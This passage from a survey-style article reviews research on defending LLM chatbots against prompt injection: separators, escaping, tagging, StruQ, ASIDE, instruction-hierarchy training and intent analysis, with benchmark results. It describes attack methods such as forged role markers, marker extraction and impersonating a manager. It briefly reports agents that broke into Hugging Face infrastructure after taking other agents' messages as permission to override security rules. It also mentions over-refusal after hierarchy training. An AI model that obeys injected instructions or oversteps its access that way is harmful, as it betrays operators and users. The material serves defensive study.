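In another example, Wang and colleagues combine 1,000 separators with a p of 1 per cent and get 1.099 per cent. Most of that improvement comes from the lower p, since 100 separators with the same p would give 1.99 per cent. When the attacker has not seen the list, they drop the term for a correct guess and keep the rest of the formula. Strictly, an attacker with no chance of guessing should succeed with probability p, but with 100 separators the difference is only a twentieth of a percentage point.

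Wang and colleagues tried to lower p. They began with 100 separators, kept 20 that failed against strong attacks less than 20 per cent of the time, and had a language model produce variations on the best ones over several rounds. This produced 84 separators with an average p of 5 per cent or less. Long markers made of ordinary keyboard characters worked best, especially those containing a word such as BEGIN. No emoji separator had a p below 10 per cent, perhaps because the model treated emoji as decoration.

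The wording of the sentence that explains the markers to the model also mattered a great deal. Wang and colleagues tried five versions on GPT-3.5 with the same list of separators, and the attack success rate ranged from 21 per cent to 95 per cent. The best version stated where the user's input began and ended, told the model to ignore instructions inside it, and repeated the task. The worst declared a valid zone for input and briefly warned about external commands. Both sound sensible, so a developer who didn't test them could easily have chosen the wrong one.

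The main test by Wang and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest because the models it used are old. The application summarised whatever text the user supplied. They collected 1,200 attacks in twelve categories and ran each one five times on each of four models, making 6,000 attempts per model. Another model judged whether each answer followed the attacker's instruction.

| Model | Attack success rate, all categories | Attack success rate, most successful category |
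|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4 | 1.92% | 5.80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% | 10.00% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.17% | 33.40% |

An attacker can keep using whichever category works best, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to the risk. On both GPT models, the most successful category was the type of attack Willison used in 2023. Wang and colleagues give no rates for the same attacks on an undefended application, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures were due to the separators.

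In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) made separators almost impossible to guess. For every request, their software generates a new separator from the time, a session identifier and a random number. Each separator contains a code with 2⁹⁶ possible values, so 1/n is negligible and the chance of a breach is simply p. They tried 16 inputs on Llama 3.3 70B, and most never succeeded against the new separators. But one attack, a disguised instruction with an urgent tone, succeeded in 38 of 100 attempts, down from 88 of 100 with separators from the old list. On the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same attack succeeded 38 times, down from 45, a difference that could be due to chance.

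The fall from 88 to 38 is a real gain, but it probably did not come from making the separators harder to guess, since this attack does not seem to have involved guessing one. Perhaps the new markers had more effect on Llama's output because of their format. In the formula, p fell to 38 per cent for this attack, and additional separators would not lower it further.

Dorzhiev and Liu also tested an attack in which the user asks the model to repeat its markers, and the model did so every time. Their markers change with each request, so a leaked one is useless for the next. But AWS's random string stays the same until the session ends, so a user who obtains it can keep using it.

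The best argument for tagging may be that it rarely worsens the answers to ordinary requests, so it is worth having even if it stops only some attacks. Dorzhiev and Liu ran 100 ordinary requests and had a model score the answers out of five. The average was 5.00 with the new separators and 4.96 with no defence.

### What escaping removes

Escaping also has limits, which Rashidi (2026) measured in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*. Handlebars, a widely used program for filling the slots in a template, can insert a value unchanged or escape it first. Its escaping is meant to protect web pages, so it rewrites the characters that have a special meaning there, such as angle brackets and quotation marks. But a forged marker in a prompt need not contain any of those characters.

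Rashidi examined six families of markers that applications use to show a model who is speaking. Escaping disabled all the markers in three families, which rely on angle brackets, but changed nothing in two others, which use colons or hash signs. In the sixth, a third of the markers survived. This part of the study didn't require a model, because the result depends only on which characters Handlebars rewrites.

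Rashidi then tested four models in 16 scenarios, including customer support, email triage and translation. In each scenario, the operator's text contains a legitimate task and a secret, and the attacker controls a single field. The attack tries either to make the model drop its task and print a particular word, or to make it reveal the secret. The seven types of attack are the six families plus plain instructions that imitate no marker. Two ways of filling the slot, seven types of attack, two aims and 16 scenarios make 448 prompts, and 32 harmless prompts for comparison bring the total to 480. Each model received every prompt three times, for 5,760 trials across the four models.

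| Model | Dropped its task, unescaped | Dropped its task, escaped | Revealed the secret, unescaped | Revealed the secret, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Escaping had a statistically significant effect in only two of these comparisons, those measuring how often GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini dropped their tasks. Part of the reason is that plain instructions, which contain no forged marker for escaping to remove, made the three OpenAI models drop their tasks in 88 to 100 per cent of trials with or without escaping. Escaping did help in some cases where the marker mattered. On GPT-4o mini, it cut the success rate for one family of angle-bracket markers from 56 per cent to 12 per cent, but the rate for the colon family stayed at 100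 per cent.

The choice of model mattered far more than escaping did. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack, while the much newer GPT-4.1 mini dropped its task nearly as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo. A value of p measured on one model is therefore a poor estimate of p for another.

These four models are all well behind the best models of late 2026. The test was also hard, because Rashidi sent the operator's text and the attacker's field to the model together as a single user message, which gave the operator's rules no special status. An application that sends its system prompt separately might do better, while some software for running models locally might do worse because it can turn a surviving marker into a special token that the model was trained to treat as a change of speaker. Rashidi recommends leaving escaping on, since it is free, and also neutralising whatever characters the application's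 own markers use.

### When the user's text really is data

For the shop's translated reviews, the tagged text really is data. The shop decided in advance that every review should be translated into Spanish, and nothing a customer writes in one should change that. If a review contains an order to the model, the model should translate the order. A model that followed the shop's instruction perfectly would defeat every attempt to change its task without refusing any honest customer.

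Summaries and many kinds of classification work in the same way. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, text inside quotation marks, XML or similar formats has no authority unless some unquoted text gives it authority. For example, if a model is filtering spam and a comment tells language models that it is not spam, the model should treat that claim as part of the comment and still classify the comment as spam. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully behave as the document described. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) reports that tags or random tokens around the input were effective in another fixed task, deciding whether a social media account is a bot, where the attacker supplies text for the model to classify.

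Users often have little to gain from attacking a fixed-task application, for example by tricking a translation page into writing a poem. An attack is more serious if the prompt contains a secret or if other people rely on the output, as with the shop's published translations or a spam filter.

Suppose a customer types "Please file a return for the lamp" to a shop's chatbot. The application puts XML tags around her message, and the system prompt tells the model to treat tagged text as data and follow no instructions in it. The model could still translate or summarise her message, but it can't file the return without disobeying the system prompt.

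If a shop tried this, its chatbot might well still work, because the model would follow reasonable requests despite the tags. But the model would then be choosing which tagged instructions to follow by their content, much as it did before the shop added the tags, so a dishonest customer would only need to make his request sound reasonable.

OpenAI strongly advises developers to quote untrusted data, but says they can put an end user's instructions unquoted in an ordinary user message. In a chat, quoting those instructions would remove the authority they need.

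### What the tests mean by a direct attack

Several papers report that tagging works well against direct prompt injection, but these results usually do not cover the dishonest customer. *Robustness via Referencing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "direct" in the ordinary sense, to mean that the user is the attacker. However, the applications it considers for direct attacks perform one fixed task, such as summarising, and treat everything the user sends as data.

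Chen and colleagues' defence goes further than ordinary tags. The application splits the user's text into short lines and puts a numbered tag on each, with the operator's instruction as line 1. The model must give the line number of each instruction it carries out, along with its answer. Ordinary software then keeps the answer to line 1 and deletes the rest. The model may still follow an attacker's instruction on line 11, but the user never sees the result. Chen and colleagues got the idea from successful attacks in which the model wrote that it was now answering the second instruction.

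The tests of direct attacks used 208 samples, three small open models and five types of attack. With no defence, success rates were between 45 and 86 per cent. A simpler method of marking the data, which is closer to ordinary tagging, left them between 24 and 86 per cent. With numbered lines, they were all below 3 per cent. On the Qwen2 7B model, one type of attack, again the type Willison had described, succeeded 85.58 per cent of the time both with the simpler marking and without it. Numbered lines reduced accuracy only slightly, by an average of 1.53 percentage points on a test of classifying sentiment.

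These results assume that an attacker who writes in ordinary language does not know about the defence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who learned which tag the software keeps could try to imitate it, so they tested a version that picks the tag at random for each interaction. That version also performed well. An attacker might still guess the tag, as with Wang and colleagues' separators, but choosing from a larger set makes this less likely.

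In the shop's chatbot, though, this defence would delete the answer to every customer. Line 1 holds the shop's instruction, so a customer's request to return a lamp must be on a later line. The shop could put the customer's request on line 1, but then the software would also keep the answer to a dishonest customer's request.

Other tests have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues mention customer support as a use for agents, but the agent in their test only summarises text, and they leave dialogue to future work. Rashidi's attacker controls a field that could contain a customer's support ticket, but the model is supposed to perform a set task on the ticket, not follow instructions in it.

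*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the shop's situation. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. Their chatbot had three secrets in its system prompt, and putting tags around the user's messages protected the secrets for 84 rounds of ten attacks, even though the attacker learned from each round. The shop's problem is harder because some of its customers are entitled to the refund they ask for, whereas the chatbot had no reason to give its secrets to anyone.

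### Tags inside a conversation

Parts of a conversation can still be data. If the shop adds a separate box for pasted material, it can put tags around its contents and leave the customer's question outside them. An honest customer intends the pasted text to be treated as data, so the tags match her intention and may protect her from a hostile sentence in that text.

The shop could also turn part of the chat into a fixed task. For example, a return form could ask for the order number and a reason, and the model could sort the reason into "damaged", "wrong item" or "changed my mind". The reason is then data, so it makes sense to put tags around it. The tags should make it harder for the customer to get the model to do anything except choose a category, but the customer can still claim that an undamaged table arrived broken.

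Some text is part instruction and part data. In another of OpenAI's examples, a customer-service model receives a customer's stored preferences in quotation marks. The developer asks the model to follow them on style but ignore anything that would affect the substance of its answers. The preferences include a particular thank-you phrase and any shipping discount the customer wants. The model should use the phrase and refuse the discount. The developer gave the quoted text a little authority, but the model has to infer where that authority ends.

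An operator could similarly put a customer's whole message in tags. The system prompt could explain that the tagged text comes from a customer, that the model should help with it, and that nothing in it can change the shop's rules. This is more accurate than calling the message data, and it lets the honest customer return her lamp. It may also help against a customer who adds a paragraph claiming to come from the shop's manager, since that paragraph would be inside the customer's tags. But the model now has to follow instructions from both the shop and the customer and put the shop's first when they conflict. How reliably it does that depends on its training.

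## Training models to separate and rank instructions

A company that trains or adapts a model can teach it to follow instructions in one part of its input and ignore them in the rest. Or the company can let several sources give instructions and teach the model which to prefer when they conflict. Separation suits translating the furniture shop's reviews, but the shop's chatbot needs a ranking because it has to take instructions from customers.

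### Separators that a user cannot type

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) built the kind of system Willison had hoped for in 2022, with separate fields for instructions and data. The application passes both parts to a front end, ordinary code that joins them into one sequence with reserved tokens as separators. Customers can't forge a separator because the front end deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of these tokens. It repeats the search until it finds nothing more, since a deletion can bring together the two halves of another separator.

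The separators have no effect until the model learns what they mean. Chen, Piet and colleagues started from a standard collection of instructions, each with a good answer and many with some data to work on. They left half of the examples unchanged and, in the other half, added a stray instruction to the data wherever there was any. Some stray instructions came directly after the data, and others came after a fake answer and fake separators, as in the attack Willison described in 2023. The researchers trained the model to answer the real instruction and ignore any stray one.

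They tested the method on two small open models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The training cut the success rate of hand-written attacks from as much as 96 per cent to at most 2 per cent. For attacks using separators that only resembled the real ones, the rate fell from 96 per cent to at most 1 per cent. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

Attacks found by automated search succeeded more often. In one method, a language model writes an attack, tests it and improves it. Its success rate fell from 97 to 9 per cent on Llama, but only from 100 to 36 per cent on Mistral. A stronger method, which uses the target model's internal calculations to choose each change to the text, still succeeded 58 per cent of the time on Llama and 56 per cent on Mistral. A shop's customer could not normally run it, because it needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Narisetty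 and colleagues cite later tests in which a version of this search adapted to StruQ succeeded almost every time on one benchmark and 80 to 100 per cent of the time on another.

### A second embedding for data

StruQ's separators mark where the data begins, but they don't mark the individual words inside it. A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the token. The embeddings form a table E with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In a standard model, the word "refund" has the same embedding whether the operator or the customer wrote it, so later stages have to distinguish the two from context.

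Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each token a different embedding when it appears in data. Learning a second table would double the size of this part of the model, so they compute the new embedding from the old one with a fixed rotation. They split the d numbers into pairs and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a).

If the embedding of "refund" begins with 3 and 1, its data version begins with −1 and 3. This rotation puts each data embedding at right angles to the original, since a·(−b) + b·a = 0 for every pair of numbers (a, b). It also preserves the distances between embeddings, so words with similar embeddings in instructions also have similar embeddings in data. Because the application tells the model which tokens are data, an attacker has no marker to forge, and no sequence of characters can undo the rotation.

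### What the rotation achieved

Zverev and colleagues applied the method to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Mistral. They started from models that had learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, and trained them on about 52,000 examples that contained no attacks. For comparison, they trained a standard version of each model on the same examples. This version had special tokens around the instructions and the data, and a prompt explaining which was which, so it already had a reasonable defence.

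They first measured separation directly, by putting an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part and checking whether the model carried it out only when it was in the instruction part. The rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. In a further test, they gave the words of the planted instruction their ordinary embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then followed the instruction almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself caused the improvement.

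They then ran four tests of direct attacks and four of indirect attacks. The table gives the average attack success rate across the six models.

| Test | Type of attack | Standard model | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust | Direct | 45.2% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf | Direct | 56.1% | 46.7% |
| Purple | Direct | 73.1% | 70.3% |
| RuLES | Direct | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| BIPIA-text | Indirect | 14.7% | 4.9% |
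| BIPIA-code | Indirect | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ-ID | Indirect | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ-OOD | Indirect | 45% | 36% |

Zverev and colleagues report that the average success rate of direct attacks fell by 8.6 percentage points on TensorTrust, 9.4 on Gandalf and 2.7 on Purple, and did not change on RuLES. More than a third of the attacks still succeeded on TensorTrust, nearly half on Gandalf and over 70 per cent on the other two. In some cases the success rate rose, for example from 66.0 to 78.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 on RuLES. The success rate of indirect attacks fell proportionally much more, by two thirds on BIPIA-text.

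Zverev and colleagues regard any improvement as an added benefit, since it came from ordinary training, and a company could add training against attacks on top. That is fair, and an older method that adds a learned shift to the data embeddings made results slightly worse on three of the four direct tests. But the gap between the two types of attack matters for the shop. It may arise because a model can break a rule without treating the attacker's text as an instruction. If the most natural answer to a customer's question contains a secret, the model can reveal it just by answering.

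ASIDE also requires the application to label each token in advance as instruction or data. An email program can do this, because the contents of an email are always data. Zverev and colleagues don't address general chat or conversations of more than one turn. Suppose a customer writes, "Please file a return for the lamp, which arrived with a cracked base." The request for a return is an instruction, but the description of the damage is data. Rotating the whole message would cause the same problem as putting it all in tags. If the shop rotates nothing, a dishonest customer's words get the same embeddings as the shop's own. Sorting the message phrase by phrase would require another model, which the dishonest customer could try to fool.

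Later work in this line states its assumptions about the user more explicitly. The StruQ paper allowed for a malicious user whose text was data. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) leave the model unchanged and use StruQ's training examples to learn five extra embeddings, which an operator can put at the start of the input when security matters. On the largest test, hand-written attacks succeeded 0.24 per cent of the time on average. But the paper distinguishes its setting, "where the user and system are benign, and the environment is malicious", from jailbreaking.

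### Teaching a model to rank its sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models were easy to attack because they often gave the system prompt the same priority as text from users and strangers. They proposed ranking the operator's system prompt first, the user's message second and the output of tools last. Under this scheme, a model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranking ones ("aligned"). If the instruction is misaligned, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

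Wallace and colleagues needed training examples of both aligned and misaligned instructions. For the aligned ones, they had a model write requests with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and then split them up. The system prompt might ask for a poem and the user for Spanish, and the correct answer satisfied the whole request. For the misaligned ones, a model wrote system prompts containing rules, such as never giving legal advice, and then user messages meant to get round them. The correct answer was usually what the model would have written without seeing the user's instruction. For fixed tasks such as summarising, they treated every instruction in the user's text as misaligned, which amounts to separating instructions from data.

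The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, and its resistance to attacks improved by up to 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30 per cent, although the examples included none. Training worked far better than describing the ranking in the system prompt. But the model also refused more harmless requests on two tests that the researchers had designed to be confusing, for instance by making harmless messages look like jailbreaks.

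OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of that model in which existing attacks succeeded 68 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 75 per cent on another. Evidently, attackers could still easily overcome a model's trained preference for the operator's instructions in 2024.

### Training against an attacker that learns

OpenAI now ranks four sources of instructions, because it separates its own rules from the operator's. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists them from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and tool. The system message holds OpenAI's rules, and the developer message holds the operator's standing instructions, which most other publications call the system prompt.

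Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that would satisfy the i-th source, starting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none does.

The shop's discount rule excludes any reply offering a discount that isn't on the current list. If a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, many of the remaining replies meet her request, and the model should choose one of them. If she demands a sofa at half price, none of them do, so the model should ignore the demand.

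Training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a reward.

1. A language model writes a rule for a higher-ranking source, such as never revealing a certain PIN, together with a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it.
2. An attacking model writes a lower-ranking message intended to get the rule broken. It tries the message on the model in training, sees the result and revises the message, within a fixed number of attempts.
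3. The model in training writes several replies to the final message, and the program checks each one.
4. The training process makes replies that passed the check more likely.

A model could earn rewards in many of these tasks by refusing everything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the request only looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. When they left these tasks out, average resistance to attacks rose slightly from 94.1 per cent to 95.7, but the average score on harmless requests fell from 95.0 per cent to 83.1.

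After they trained GPT-5-Mini in this way, it correctly handled 95 per cent of conversations in which the user's instructions conflicted with the operator's, up from 83 per cent. Its ordinary answers became slightly worse, winning 66 per cent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model's answers, down from 71 per cent.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bonus for success, and let them keep refining their attempts. The attackers succeeded in 36.2 per cent of their assignments against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per assignment against the trained model. This result is more useful than a score on fixed attacks, because a dishonest customer can also try again. The researchers then froze the trained model's weights and trained an attacking model against it. The attacking model's success rate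 began low and gradually climbed.

The kind of conflict used in training also seems to matter. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (October 2026) pointed out that existing training sets mostly contain conflicts between two restrictions, or between a restriction and a task. They wrote 9,544 examples in which two whole tasks conflict. In one, the system prompt is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct reply is the user's message inside XML tags, with its case unchanged. Ordinary code can work out both the right and wrong answers, so the training does not rely on another model's judgement.

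Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues measure conflict resistance as a model's performance on a task with conflicting instructions divided by its performance on the same task without them. A model that scores 80 per cent without a conflict and 60 per cent with one has a conflict resistance of 75 per cent. Training on the new examples raised average conflict resistance by 34.3 points on Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points on Gemma4-12B, over four benchmarks that mostly resemble real uses. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models, so the gain against such attackers is unknown.

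Their training teaches the model to treat the higher-ranking instruction as a function and the lower-ranking message as the data the function operates on. This combines ranking with separation and would suit the shop's translated reviews very well. A chatbot trained only on such examples might become too reluctant to take instructions from customers. The researchers found that in a few cases models performed better with a conflict than without one. They interpret this as excessive defence and recommend mixing in examples without conflict.

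### How well models keep the operator's rules

Not every model ranks the sources of its instructions in the intended order. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares eight models on conflicts about format, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, others the user, and in the rest the position of an instruction made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. Its internal activity showed whether it would follow the system prompt or the user, and the researchers raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13 per cent to 53 per cent by altering that activity. That experiment covered only four conflicts.

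*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a larger comparison from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, some of them set in retail. Some users ask outright for something forbidden. Others make a request whose natural answer would break a rule, such as asking for a couple of examples when the system prompt bans the word "example". On average, the models followed the operator's rule 84.6 per cent of the time. The table shows seven of them, with separate figures for rules about which tools the model may call and rules about permitted topics and opinions.

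| Model | All rules | Which tools it may call | Topics and opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 81.1% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 81.6% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 89.9% | 96.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 66.7% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 41.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 41.3% | 72.6% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 71.0% | 93.8% |

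An operator would probably prefer these figures reversed, because a shop's chatbot that strays from the subject of furniture is a nuisance, while one that calls a forbidden tool can cost money. Newer models are available, and the attacks were fixed in advance, so the figures are better for comparing models and kinds of rule than for predicting how often an attack would work today.

The wording of a rule also affected compliance. On 99 conflicts in which the user asked directly for something forbidden, compliance averaged 78.3 per cent when the rule was stated plainly. It rose to 93.2 per cent when the system prompt added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. When the prompt also dictated the exact refusal, the score fell to 85.0 per cent, but a model then had to use that wording to pass. Guo and colleagues found that reminders help less once a model has had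 strong training. Repeating the operator's rule after the user's message made GPT-5-Mini more resistant with little loss of ability. On the trained version, measures of this kind added little resistance and reduced ability more, and some reduced both.

Recent models from the large laboratories resist direct attacks much better. In 2026 OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, and used it in training GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on a benchmark of direct attacks as GPT-5.5, which was four months older. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from an August update to the model's system card, where OpenAI describes its safety tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time.

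McCauley and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, with average compliance of 69.6 per cent when the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output. Ranking may therefore work best against the user, where isolation is weakest. But the figure of one in 2,000 comes from attacks by the same model that helped train GPT-5.6 Sol, and a person with different ideas might succeed more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a newer model, includes a caution about a different group of tests, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies here.

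### Requests that no rule mentions

Even a model that always ranked its sources correctly would leave some decisions open. Suppose the shop's system prompt covers discounts, returns and other customers' orders but does not mention late deliveries. The chatbot can issue store credit for cancelled orders. A customer writes that his sofa came a week late and asks for $50 in credit. By Guo and colleagues' definition, some replies satisfy both the shop's rules and the customer, so the model should grant the request whether or not the sofa was late. The customer has not tried to override any of the shop's rules.

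A broader definition of conflict would help with some of these requests. Wallace and colleagues also count an instruction as misaligned if it is unrelated to the operator's purpose, such as asking a car-sales chatbot to explain a physics equation. This definition would have ruled out the computer program that Chris White got from the car dealer's chatbot. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) also treats any action outside the scope that higher-ranking sources have authorised as a conflict. But compensation for a late sofa is ordinary business for a furniture shop, so the model would have to guess whether the shop had authorised it.

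The shop could add a general rule that forbids everything except looking up orders and filing returns. Models seem to follow such rules less reliably than narrow ones. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, average compliance was 89.5 per cent when the system prompt banned one tool, but 70.4 per cent when it banned all tools except those it named. With a general rule, the shop would also turn away honest customers whose problems it did not foresee, such as a late sofa.

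Ranking instructions also doesn't help against many jailbreaks because, as Wallace and colleagues note, they often conflict with none of the model's earlier instructions. A shop, for example, has little reason to write a rule about weapons. If the prompt does include safety rules, a harmful request can conflict with them, and the model can follow the higher-ranked instruction. With such rules in place, the training by Guo and colleagues cut unsafe replies from 6.6 per cent to 0.7 per cent. But someone must first write a suitable rule, and requests that are harmful only because of their purpose are difficult to list.

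### Rules that need interpretation

A rule can also be ambiguous. Suppose the shop accepts returns "within 30 days", and a customer asks to return a table 34 days after she ordered it and 27 days after it arrived. She says the period begins on delivery. The shop may have meant the order date, but she isn't asking the chatbot to break the rule. Both readings keep the shop's instruction above hers, so the ranking doesn't determine which one the chatbot should use.

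*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* divides the task into stages. A model must identify the relevant instructions, discard any that conflict with a higher-ranking one, and then write a reply that follows the rest. The ranking determines only which of two conflicting instructions the model should discard. The model must still judge from their meaning whether they conflict, and a dishonest customer can exploit this by agreeing with the rule on damaged goods but arguing that a faint scratch is damage.

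Current training gives models limited practice with ambiguous cases. Guo and colleagues deliberately excluded them because their checking programs need a definite right answer. They used rules that code can check, such as including a certain word or never printing a PIN. *How Language Models Choose Sides* uses rules on format and style for the same reason, and leaves open whether its findings extend to conflicts over meaning or safety. There is some evidence that the training carries over to less definite rules. In one of OpenAI's tests, a maths tutor has to help a pupil and may give hints, but must not reveal the answer. GPT-5-Mini obeyed the operator 97 per cent of the time before the training and 99 per cent after it. However, the operator in that test had decided that hints were acceptable, whereas the shop never decided about scratches.

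An operator can resolve known ambiguities by rewriting the rules. For example, "within 30 days of delivery" settles the case of the table. But each clarification takes effort, and the shop usually learns that it needs one only after a customer finds the gap.

### Users who have real authority

Suppose the shop's manager, working from home, opens the chat window that customers use and tells the chatbot to accept a late return from someone whose parcel went astray. She is entitled to make this exception, but her message has a user's rank and conflicts with the shop's deadline, so a well-trained model will refuse. That refusal would be correct if a dishonest customer claiming to be the manager had sent exactly the same message. Both messages have the same rank because rank depends on where a message entered the application, not on who wrote it.

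Ordinary customers also have some authority. A customer may cancel her own order or change where it goes, and the shop wants the chatbot to obey her. A thief who has taken over her account has the same rank and can ask for the same things, and his requests don't conflict with any instruction from the shop.

A finer ranking could distinguish more kinds of user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with five levels, in which breaking a higher-level rule incurs a larger penalty. A shop using such a model might rank its staff above its customers, but it would still need a reliable way to decide each person's level. The text of a message is a poor guide because attackers often impersonate a higher-ranking source. Guo and colleagues tested for this, and their training improved resistance on the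 test. Mistakes about authority can be serious even when nobody is trying to deceive the model. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while working on test tasks, broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override their security rules.

The shop can solve the manager's problem outside the model by having her log in. Its own code then adds a line to the system prompt saying that the current user is a manager who may extend deadlines. This line has the operator's rank, so her request no longer conflicts with any higher-ranked instruction, and customers cannot add such a line by typing. A shop without staff accounts could put a passphrase in the system prompt and tell the chatbot to obey anyone who types it, but customers could then try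 to extract the passphrase, just as the attacks in the Gandalf test try to extract a password from a system prompt.

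## Judging what the user intends

A chatbot that ranks its instructions perfectly can still help someone who means harm, because many harmful requests don't contradict any instruction. For example, a customer might ask the furniture shop's chatbot how to open a locked cabinet without the key. The shop has no rule about locks, and most people who ask this own the cabinet and have lost the key, but a burglar could ask in the same words. Intent analysis tries to handle such requests by having a model work out what the user wants to achieve before it answers.

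Researchers also use the name for a quite different defence, which has nothing to do with the user's purpose.

### Where an instruction came from

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents IntentGuard, a defence that works in three steps. The "intent" here is the model's, meaning which instructions in its input it is going to carry out.

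1. The model lists the instructions it is going to follow as part of its written reasoning. The software prompts it for this list at the start of the reasoning and again at the end, in case the model changes course in between.
2. Ordinary code compares each listed instruction with short stretches of the input to find out where it came from.
3. If an instruction came from an untrusted stretch, such as a tool's output, the application either asks the user to confirm it or removes the suspect text and runs the model again.

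This works well against hidden instructions. With the open model Qwen3-32B, it cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 72.3 per cent to 9.2 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 100 per cent to 8.5 per cent on a benchmark of tasks on real websites. It raised no false alarms on harmless tasks. But the lists were not always complete. In one test under attack, the model carried out 10.9 per cent of the instructions without having listed them.

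Kang and colleagues treat the user's prompt as trusted, as the isolation designs do. If a user wants a to-do list in an email carried out, for example, they expect her to mark the email as trusted. When a dishonest customer asks for a refund, the model lists his request, the code traces it to him, and the application goes ahead. Even a complete list of instructions would not prevent this, since customers are allowed to give instructions. To stop him, the application would need to infer what he is trying to achieve.

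### Stating the purpose before answering

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method of this second kind. It argued that jailbreaks often hide a harmful question in an elaborate, harmless-looking setting, so the model attends to the setting and overlooks the question. The method adds only two instructions and needs no training.

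1. The application puts an instruction in front of the user's message. It tells the model to identify the essential purpose of the message, with attention to safety, ethics and the law, and not to answer yet.
2. The model writes a short statement of the purpose.
3. The application adds a second instruction, telling the model to answer the original message with that purpose in mind and to keep to its safety rules.
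4. The model writes its answer with the whole exchange in view.

If S is the system prompt, U the user's message, and I₁ and I₂ the two added instructions, the model M produces

R₁ = M(S, I₁ + U), then R₂ = M(S, I₁ + U, R₁, I₂).

R₁ is the statement of purpose and R₂ is the answer the user sees. The user's message U is part of the input for both, so an attacker's text can affect the statement and also affect the answer directly.

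Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, on up to five collections of attacks. The two-stage method cut the average attack success rate from 72.7 per cent to 3.8 per cent on the five most vulnerable models, and from 13.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent on the other three, which included GPT-3.5. Asking the model to state a message's purpose also worked much better than asking whether the message was harmful. On Vicuna-13B, a small open model, attacks succeeded 42.8 per cent of the time on average with the question about harm, and 1.1 per cent with the two-stage method.

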